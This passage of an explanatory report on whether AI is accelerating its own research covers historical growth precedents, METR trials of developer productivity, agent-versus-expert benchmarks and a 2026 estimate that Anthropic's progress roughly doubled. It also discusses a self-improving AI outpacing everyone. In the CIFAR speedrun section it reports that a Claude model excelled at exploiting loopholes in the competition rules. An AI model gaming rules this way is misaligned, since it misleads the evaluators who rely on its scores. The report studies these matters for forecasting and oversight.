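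Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data would add little, so they propose experiments. One would randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improved an algorithm. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the two-thirds weight implies. Others would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better data. An explosion might be less likely if most improvement depends on data. They acknowledge that tests at the scale of the largest models would cost as much as training such a model, which few organisations could afford.

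AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence from their own financial records. Cunningham and colleagues extend the OpenAI calculation to a third input, the computing power used to run AI that does research, and weight each input by its share of spending. Because public estimates of compute since 2024 are uncertain, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they spend on experiments, by research area and over time. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

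## Earlier accelerations as precedents

Estimates of r come from fields in which people did nearly all of the research, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens once a technology does much of the work of improving itself. No technology has yet done all of that work, but the world economy, the human brain and the computer chip have each taken part in something like a feedback loop, and both sides of the takeoff debate cite them as precedents.

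### Growth modes in the world economy

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The data fit three periods of exponential growth well, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an even earlier period, although brain size doesn't measure output.

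| Mode | Became dominant | Doubling time | Speedup over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4900 BC | 909 years | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because this version of the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a very gradual transition, only half complete by 2020. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson instead used the modern economy's doubling time of 15 years, which makes growth under industry about 60 times as fast as under farming. If another transition sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson calculated that even if this transition were as gradual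 as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

In the Industrial Revolution, the first doubling of the pace of economic growth was followed by several more. The pace rose 60-fold over roughly three centuries, which is nearly six doublings, or about one every 50 years. Other speedups faded. Hanson's curve does not capture fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, in which output rose above the trend and then fell back. He also notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy starts to limit them. Very rarely, one of them transforms the economy and raises overall growth to its own rate.

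The data behind all this are thin. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, which for most of history were derived from population estimates, and only two covered the time before 10,000 BC. His preferred curve also implies that the world economy should have been growing by nearly 6 per cent a year around 2020, but it grew by about 3 per cent a year in the decade before the pandemic. History does show that growth can speed up 60-fold and stay at the faster rate, but two transitions are too few for us to estimate how often a doubled pace leads to such a transition.

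### More people, more ideas

The same record might also come from continuous acceleration, as Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth*. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the economist Michael Kremer applied this theory in 1993 to population figures going back a million years. In its simplest form it looks like this:

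growth rate of population = c × population

If a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, a world of 200 million people grows twice as fast as a world of 100 million. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so the population becomes infinite on a definite date, as computing speed does in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. In 1960, researchers fitted such a curve to population, and it reached infinity early in the twenty-first century. Hanson fitted one to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004.

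For thousands of years populations had grown when food supplies allowed, but then richer families began to have fewer children, and extra output went into higher living standards instead. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. Research kept expanding, but largely because societies devoted a bigger share of their people and money to it. In the basic model, ε had collapsed, meaning that better technology no longer produced more researchers by itself. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900.

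AI could restore the feedback from output to further growth. Coefficient Giving notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace labour well enough, because output can then be invested in machines that produce more output. This feedback would also be faster, because a new worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate, while a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has a chip to run it on. Ord considers this delay, the generation time, decisive.

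The population loop therefore supports the idea that growth accelerates when technology can add to the supply of researchers. But extrapolating such a loop is risky, because the population loop failed for a reason that had little to do with how hard ideas were to find. An AI loop might fail similarly if a company used its extra computing power to serve customers instead of doing research, or if a government limited how much computing power the company could use.

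### What larger brains achieved

Hanson expects machine minds to make the whole economy grow much faster. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disputed whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else, perhaps within days. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) bases much of the argument for such rapid self-improvement on human evolution.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky's main point is that evolution didn't need longer and longer for each step. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a much smaller brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If brains had been getting steeply harder to improve, the later step should have taken much longer.

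He supports this with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, which takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations, or roughly 19,000 years. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, it would be a tenth as likely to spread and would take ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

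The growth of the brain during human evolution also suggests that additional thinking remained useful. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if additional thinking had been of little use, natural selection would have shrunk the brain as it became more efficient.

Natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas Yudkowsky argues that an AI redesigning itself would get better at the job as it went along. No hominid ever redesigned its own brain, so the fossil record is evidence only about how quickly improvements get harder to find (β in the basic model). Yudkowsky also concedes that selection for intelligence probably intensified as our ancestors came to compete more with their wits, which could hide some increase in the difficulty of finding improvements.

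*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's reply that people beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Sharing culture plausibly has a threshold, because a species can build on its discoveries indefinitely only if it makes them faster than it forgets them. A small difference in brains could therefore have had an enormous effect, but only once. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that research on human uniqueness attributes language and culture to several modest brain improvements, with no clear change in the brain's architecture.

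The timing of these accelerations favours Hanson. On his figures, hunter-gatherers doubled their numbers only once every 224,000 years, despite their large brains. Growth became much faster with farming and industry, when brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky agrees that essentially the same brain produced all the technology in recorded history, but he takes this as a reason to expect more from AI, because nobody has yet been able to use that technology to improve the brain itself.

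Yudkowsky also doubts that people are far past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People can't copy skills into each other's heads, but an AI system could pass on everything it has learned. A sceptic can answer that going from no accumulated knowledge to some mattered more than any later improvement, and Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly settle the question. But in *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson attributes the arrival of humans, farming and industry mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. If he is right, being able to copy skills easily and exactly is a reason to expect a fourth acceleration, though more likely one that spreads through the economy than one confined to a single project.

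Hanson puts more weight on how rare such events are. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over a few million years, but growth has jumped suddenly and stayed high only three times. He calls this a "useful if weak" starting point. Yudkowsky objects that everyone who reasons this way picks a different set of precedents and gets a different answer. The method works for predicting this year's Christmas shopping because it closely resembles last year's, but self-improving AI may differ more from farming and industry than they did from each other. In 2019, Hanson also used past rates of progress to estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away, which already looks much too late.

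In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gives a different reason for caution about using human evolution as a precedent. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to develop technology was largely a by-product, so it could appear suddenly once the brain was good enough. AI companies deliberately train their models to do research, so skill at research should improve more steadily in AI than it did in our ancestors.

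### Computers that help design computers

Computer chips are the sceptics' best precedent, because the technology has helped to improve itself. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. By 2013 the largest desktop processors had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky notes that people could no longer design them without a computer's help. Engineers' computers became vastly more powerful over those decades, but chip density kept doubling at about the same pace, and sustaining that pace took an 18-fold increase in researchers. On this precedent, AI that helps to improve AI would just keep progress steady, and only if companies kept adding people and money.

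Progress might have slowed without better design tools, because chips also became harder to improve. The loop may have offset part of that difficulty without being strong enough to accelerate progress. Yudkowsky suggests another possibility, that Intel, then the largest chipmaker, adjusted its research spending to deliver what the industry expected under Moore's law. If so, the steadiness of the trend would partly reflect business planning and would be a poor guide to what faster research could have done.

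The main reply to the sceptics is that people remained essential throughout. A faster computer could check a circuit in less time, but an engineer who thought no faster than before still had to decide what to build. The IEEE Spectrum article uses a rising sea to explain why centuries of better machines haven't set off an explosion. Tasks that machines do best are under water, and those that people do best are on higher ground. As the water rises, machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human ones more valuable. But if much of the land is a plateau, a small further rise will flood nearly all of it. Hanson thinks machines with roughly human abilities would reach such a plateau.

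Yudkowsky once put a similar point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue on schedule even after machines became far smarter than people. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky answers that it would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty jumped just as AI took over the research. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours, and he doubts that they would still need 18 months to produce the next chip.

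They might still need much of that time to manufacture and test the chip. Yudkowsky himself thinks a self-improving AI would concentrate on its software and on acquiring existing hardware, because new chip factories take so long to yield a return. The chip precedent is therefore much more informative about partly automated research than about research that leaves no essential work for people. In late 2026, people at AI companies still did or closely supervised much of the work. At that stage, a doubled pace could level off as chip progress did.

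### A slower phase before the fast one

If AI eventually causes very fast growth, there may be a warning first. Under a test proposed by Christiano, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so most people would find even this slower phase extraordinary.

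Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an AI that can double the economy in a year, someone should have built one that can make it grow by half in a year, and that AI would already be transforming the world. He expected the gap between the two to last years. The literature on innovation gives him some support. In the 2019 interview, Hanson cited the record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.

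AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not one of them, so an observer with good statistics could have noticed intermediate stages in the acceleration. The prehistoric cases are hard to interpret because population estimates for that time are spaced a thousand years or more apart.

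Christiano's test applies to the whole economy, which limits its use as a warning. If AI software advanced much faster than physical technology, the fast phase inside AI companies might come before economic output had doubled over a four-year period. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an extreme case, the AI improves itself on existing hardware and barely affects economic statistics until late.

The underlying argument can also apply to the pace multiplier. A company whose progress will reach ten times the human pace should normally pass through two times and four times first. A doubled pace could be the early part of such an acceleration or a one-off boost, and the two would look the same at that point.

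### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His evidence includes the exponentially growing resources that AI companies need to keep up their pace, OpenAI's figures on how weak the loop is, and the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness in real research. He thinks better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing, which is close to Cotra's point that easy ideas run out.

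Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures of 9 per cent achieved and 15 per cent needed put the loop at 60 per cent of the required strength. Naam puts it at only 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the difference could come from how much weight each gives to engineers' reports of their own productivity. If labour and experiment compute count equally, the same reports imply only about a quarter of the required strength.

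Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in AI progress when he published on 27 September 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October, which is evidence against him on this point. It doesn't refute his claim about the loop, which is about how much further progress each gain would bring. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

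Yudkowsky's paper uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate the difference between a boost and a self-sustaining loop. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in stages. After each pull but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because each neutron led, on average, to slightly less than one more. After the last pull, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Fermi knew beforehand roughly where the threshold lay because he understood the physics and could measure the reactor's response. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and their estimates of the distance to the threshold range from less than a factor of two to a factor of ten.

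## Controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up research work

In a controlled experiment on AI's effect on research, researchers give some people or tasks AI help, give others less or none, and compare the results. This avoids the main weakness of the historical data, which is that staff, chips and AI all grew at once. But the experiments so far have involved small groups and short tasks, so they measure something closer to labour uplift than to the pace multiplier.

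### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

The best-known trial used AI from the first half of 2025, and its main result no longer describes current models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The programmers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

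Becker and colleagues had the developers define the tasks before the coin toss because many earlier studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more work done. Other studies had used artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server 56 per cent faster with AI, but such a server probably resembles a lot of the code that models learn from.

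The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, so they worked about 0.84 times as fast. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

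To explain the slowdown, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed. Many of the causes were specific to the setting, where experts worked on code that they knew very well and that had to meet high standards. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help elsewhere and that later models might speed up the same developers. The gap between felt and measured speed is still a reason to be cautious about estimates based on engineers' own reports, such as Cunningham and colleagues'.

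### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR 2026). Those ten now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so the raw figures alone don't establish that AI helped.

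METR nevertheless thought that it probably did, because the developers most likely to benefit were avoiding the trial. Many no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

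Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer leaves four of the five AI-assisted tasks out of the trial, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured saving is about 8 per cent.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long either job had taken. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more confidently described newer models as causing "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it is based more on what developers told METR and the likely direction of the bias than on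 the measured times.

METR listed several options, including shorter trials with better pay, assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI, and giving everyone the same task. The second would make recruitment even harder, because some people would have to give up AI altogether. Tests of AI agents working alone avoid this problem, since the human comparison group can do its work once, before anyone tests the AI.

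### AI agents against human experts

In a typical test, an AI agent and a human expert receive the same starting code, computers and way to score their progress. The task might be to make a training program run faster or to get a better result from a small model. In RE-Bench and PaperBench, two sets of research tasks from 2024 and 2025, agents did better than people on small budgets of time or money, but people overtook them as the budgets grew.

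In July, METR (2026) turned this crossing point into a measure called an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers experiments plus either the expert's labour or the cost of running the AI.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Researchers have already worked hard on it, and one of their inventions, the Muon optimiser, is now widely used. Two frequent contributors gave estimates implying that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. METR started six agent runs from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 in total.

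GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons in the six runs ranged from zero to $3,000. At METR's price for human work, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2 per cent at the point where the person overtakes the agent.

METR uses an analogy with apple picking to explain why, if an agent beats a person for $1,000, running it again would not double the gain. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, leaving none for a second agent of the same kind. A person works more slowly but can reach higher. In the basic model, adding an AI of fixed ability gives a one-off boost, and progress keeps accelerating only if new AIs can reach ideas that the old ones could not.

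Some evidence suggests that newer models can. In a similar competition to train an image classifier on CIFAR, a small dataset, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as by training for slightly fewer passes through the data. As the title suggests, Fable also excelled at exploiting loopholes in the rules, which is one reason to check high scores by hand.

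In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five research tasks before its release, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of how well the model could rate conceptual arguments. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" (those where success is easy to check), mainly because of its speedrun results. METR was uncertain but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The July horizons are therefore probably too low for the best models of late 2026, but they show why a high score on a short task doesn't imply that an agent can replace a researcher.

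### The November 2026 capability update

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, had become hard to measure by early 2026. In March, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Nobody had timed people on many of the longest tasks, so METR had estimated how long they would take.

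Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a human about one working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. That is more than the 24 hours Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year, but less than the 100 hours or more she had come to expect by March. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks.

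The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both imply that the best designs were close to the minimum standard. In another task, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

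Such tasks are important for AI research but slow to grade, because an expert has to read every answer and experts may disagree. Long tasks are also expensive. At $150 an hour, paying one person for a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and a reliable comparison needs several people and many tasks. Cotra also argues that most projects lasting months consist of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. An agent that reliably completes each part might complete the whole project, so its time horizon would no longer be a useful measure. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding how the parts fit together.

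Tests on companies' own work also give lower results than benchmarks do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

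If the ratio stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would lag the benchmarks by only about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the benchmarks overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. The extrapolated horizons depend on converting scores from one index into another, so the exact ratios are less certain than the existence of a large gap.

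### A trial in which everyone has AI

On 30 November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by comparing two AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All of them had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

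Nobody could choose their task, so the pilot avoided the selection of tasks that spoiled the earlier trial. It measures the gain from one model to the next, as Cunningham and colleagues had proposed, but not how much faster people work with AI than without it. If all research sped up 1.8-fold, the gain would meet their threshold of about 15 per cent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as long as the two models were no more than about four points apart. If labour and experiment compute count equally, research productivity would rise only 1.3-fold, and the models would have to be within about two points of each other.

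The result comes from a pilot with a single task, making a program run faster, which is the kind of work AI does best. To show whether a company was approaching the threshold, researchers would need to run similar trials on a range of research tasks and repeat them with each new model.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even if the 1.8-fold speedup applied to all research labour, AI at the company in the first worked example would improve only about 1.2 times as fast. Experiments also differ from ordinary research in several ways, which makes this estimate even less certain.

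People choose different work when they have AI. A researcher might have it draw a chart that would have taken five hours by hand, but if they would never have made the chart without AI, it wasn't worth five hours of their time. This may be why people surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speed gain of 3x but a gain of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work.

Experiments also tend to use tasks with clear scores. Training the NanoGPT model takes less than two minutes, so an agent can test many changes, although it has to repeat each test because the times vary. But a change to how a company trains its largest models may not show its full effect until the company has spent millions of dollars on training. METR expects other parts of frontier research to remain easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run. AI could therefore speed up some parts of a company's research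 much more than others.

Waiting for results also limits how much AI speeds up research. Suppose an idea takes four hours to code and 20 hours to test. If AI makes the coding 1.8 times as fast, the whole process takes about 22 hours instead of 24, so it is only 8 per cent faster. The researcher could work on another idea in the meantime, but testing that one would need more chips. METR's pilot counted active human time, so its results would not include this kind of delay.

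When the task is fixed, researchers don't choose what to try, and that choice can matter more than speed. A researcher who tests ten ideas a month and finds two that work makes as much progress as one who tests 20 and finds two. The weak results on designing evaluations suggest that in late 2026 AI still helped much less with choosing what to try than with carrying it out.

Faster individual work can also delay colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers. Their individual productivity gains persisted through May 2026, but the number of bugs per developer and the time spent reviewing code grew several times faster than those gains. The data have no randomised comparison group, so other changes in the companies may have contributed.

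Short experiments could also underestimate AI's effect. People have little time to reorganise their work around AI, and testing one person on one task leaves out the benefit of running several agents on different projects. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to know whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate AI's effect overall.

### Experiments on whether computing power limits research

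Researchers could settle the argument about compute directly by giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets at random, which would vary only the computing power. A fuller design would vary labour too, giving some teams more people or better AI, some more chips, some both and some neither. If extra labour achieved much more when it came with extra chips, compute would be holding research back.

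The differences between teams would have to be large. The formula from the section on bottlenecks, with equal weights for labour and compute, gives these results for three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

| σ | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

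With four times the labour, the possible results are too close together to distinguish in an experiment as noisy as METR's developer trials. They are easy to distinguish with 100 times the labour, but no one can hire 100 times as many researchers for a trial. A cheaper option, shown in the last column, is to cut a team's compute to a hundredth. This gives the same ratio of labour to compute, and the results differ by the same proportions.

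Such a trial would have to run long enough for teams to adapt, since a group that suddenly loses most of its chips may need months to find methods that use less compute. The teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves, or those with few chips could copy what the others had learned. And a method that works on a tiny model may not work on a large one.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a randomised experiment that varies researchers' computing power. METR's pilot comes closest, but it varied the AI model that participants used. AI agents could make a first experiment much cheaper, because a researcher can give identical copies of an agent the same problem with different numbers of chips. METR's NanoGPT runs did not vary the number of chips. The agents had continuous access to four groups of H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of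 the cost of most runs. METR thought the agents were probably using the chips inefficiently, but did not test how much they could have achieved with fewer.

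## The doubling measured at Anthropic in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic as a whole was progressing, which a trial on one task can't show. It compared the company's models over several years, including those never released, and examined what had changed inside the company. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. From 12 August to 29 October, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither asked to try unreleased models nor was given the chance. For those models, METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

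METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, and it alone decided on the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and remove non-public information from the published text. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was at work. Evidence of rapid progress might have helped both the share sale and the call for a slowdown, but it would also bring the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

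### Reading a change of pace from an index

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to get round this. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

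expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k is how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, and each model's estimated ability is its score on the index.

On its index, Epoch AI scores the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the October 2024 version at 134.3. The October score's uncertainty range, 129.9 to 138.7, includes the June score, so a reliable estimate of the pace needs scores for many models, not just two. METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, with scores for released and unreleased models. It dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could start using it.

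By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, so scores rise in a straight line when the pace of progress is steady and twice as steeply when it doubles. Forum user dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph and, in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the slope since October 2025 at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, as METR's main analysis found, scores had previously been rising by about 15 points a year.

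To test whether AI progress in general had sped up, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with one that has a break in it. A line with a break always fits at least as well, so Epoch AI required the fit to improve enough to justify the extra complexity. It also tried curves that steepen gradually. Takeoff speed depends partly on whether the pace jumped once or is still accelerating, but the two are hard to tell apart from a year of noisy scores. If Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would have made the same total progress over the next year as if its pace had climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate.

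### From 1.1 to 2.9

METR's estimates vary with how it analyses the scores. The last column of the table converts each estimate into months of progress at the earlier rate.

| Analysis | Pace relative to earlier rate | Earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 months (18–34) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 months |
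| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | 24 months (16 or 36) |

The overall judgement compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It draws on evidence besides the index, and Brinsa reports that most but not all of METR's team agreed with it.

The 1.5 to 2.8 interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR got the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that starts to solve them has improved less than its score implies, and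 the estimated recent slope is too steep.

METR gave two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding the other companies' scores could hide part of a real speedup.

An unusually slow starting period would also inflate the result. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 12 points a year while other leading companies gained 18. If Anthropic then gained 24 a year, it would have doubled its own pace but would be only a third faster than the others had been. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists a slow starting period among METR's caveats, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models had become too closely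 fitted to the benchmarks.

Anthropic may instead have made one large leap and then continued at its old pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone can support this view, with the leap coming when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model. After a single leap, scores would stay a fixed distance above the old trend, whereas at a faster pace they would keep pulling away from it. Scores for the newer unreleased models fit a faster pace better. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models.

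dprkay finds that the data also fit a mixture of the two quite well, with a leap at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That is plausible, and it would put the lasting change in pace nearer 1.6 than 1.9. It would still be a substantial acceleration.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. The public part of the argument consists mainly of ruling out other explanations.

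METR is confident that training compute was not the cause. Compute could explain a steeper slope only if it had grown faster, and METR did not find that it had. This counts against one explanation that Todd offered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* earlier in 2026. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, so Todd suggested that Anthropic might have scaled up training by an unusual amount and brought future progress forward. METR's evidence on compute doesn't rule out another of Todd's explanations, that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

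METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its interviews produced evidence for both AI and other causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

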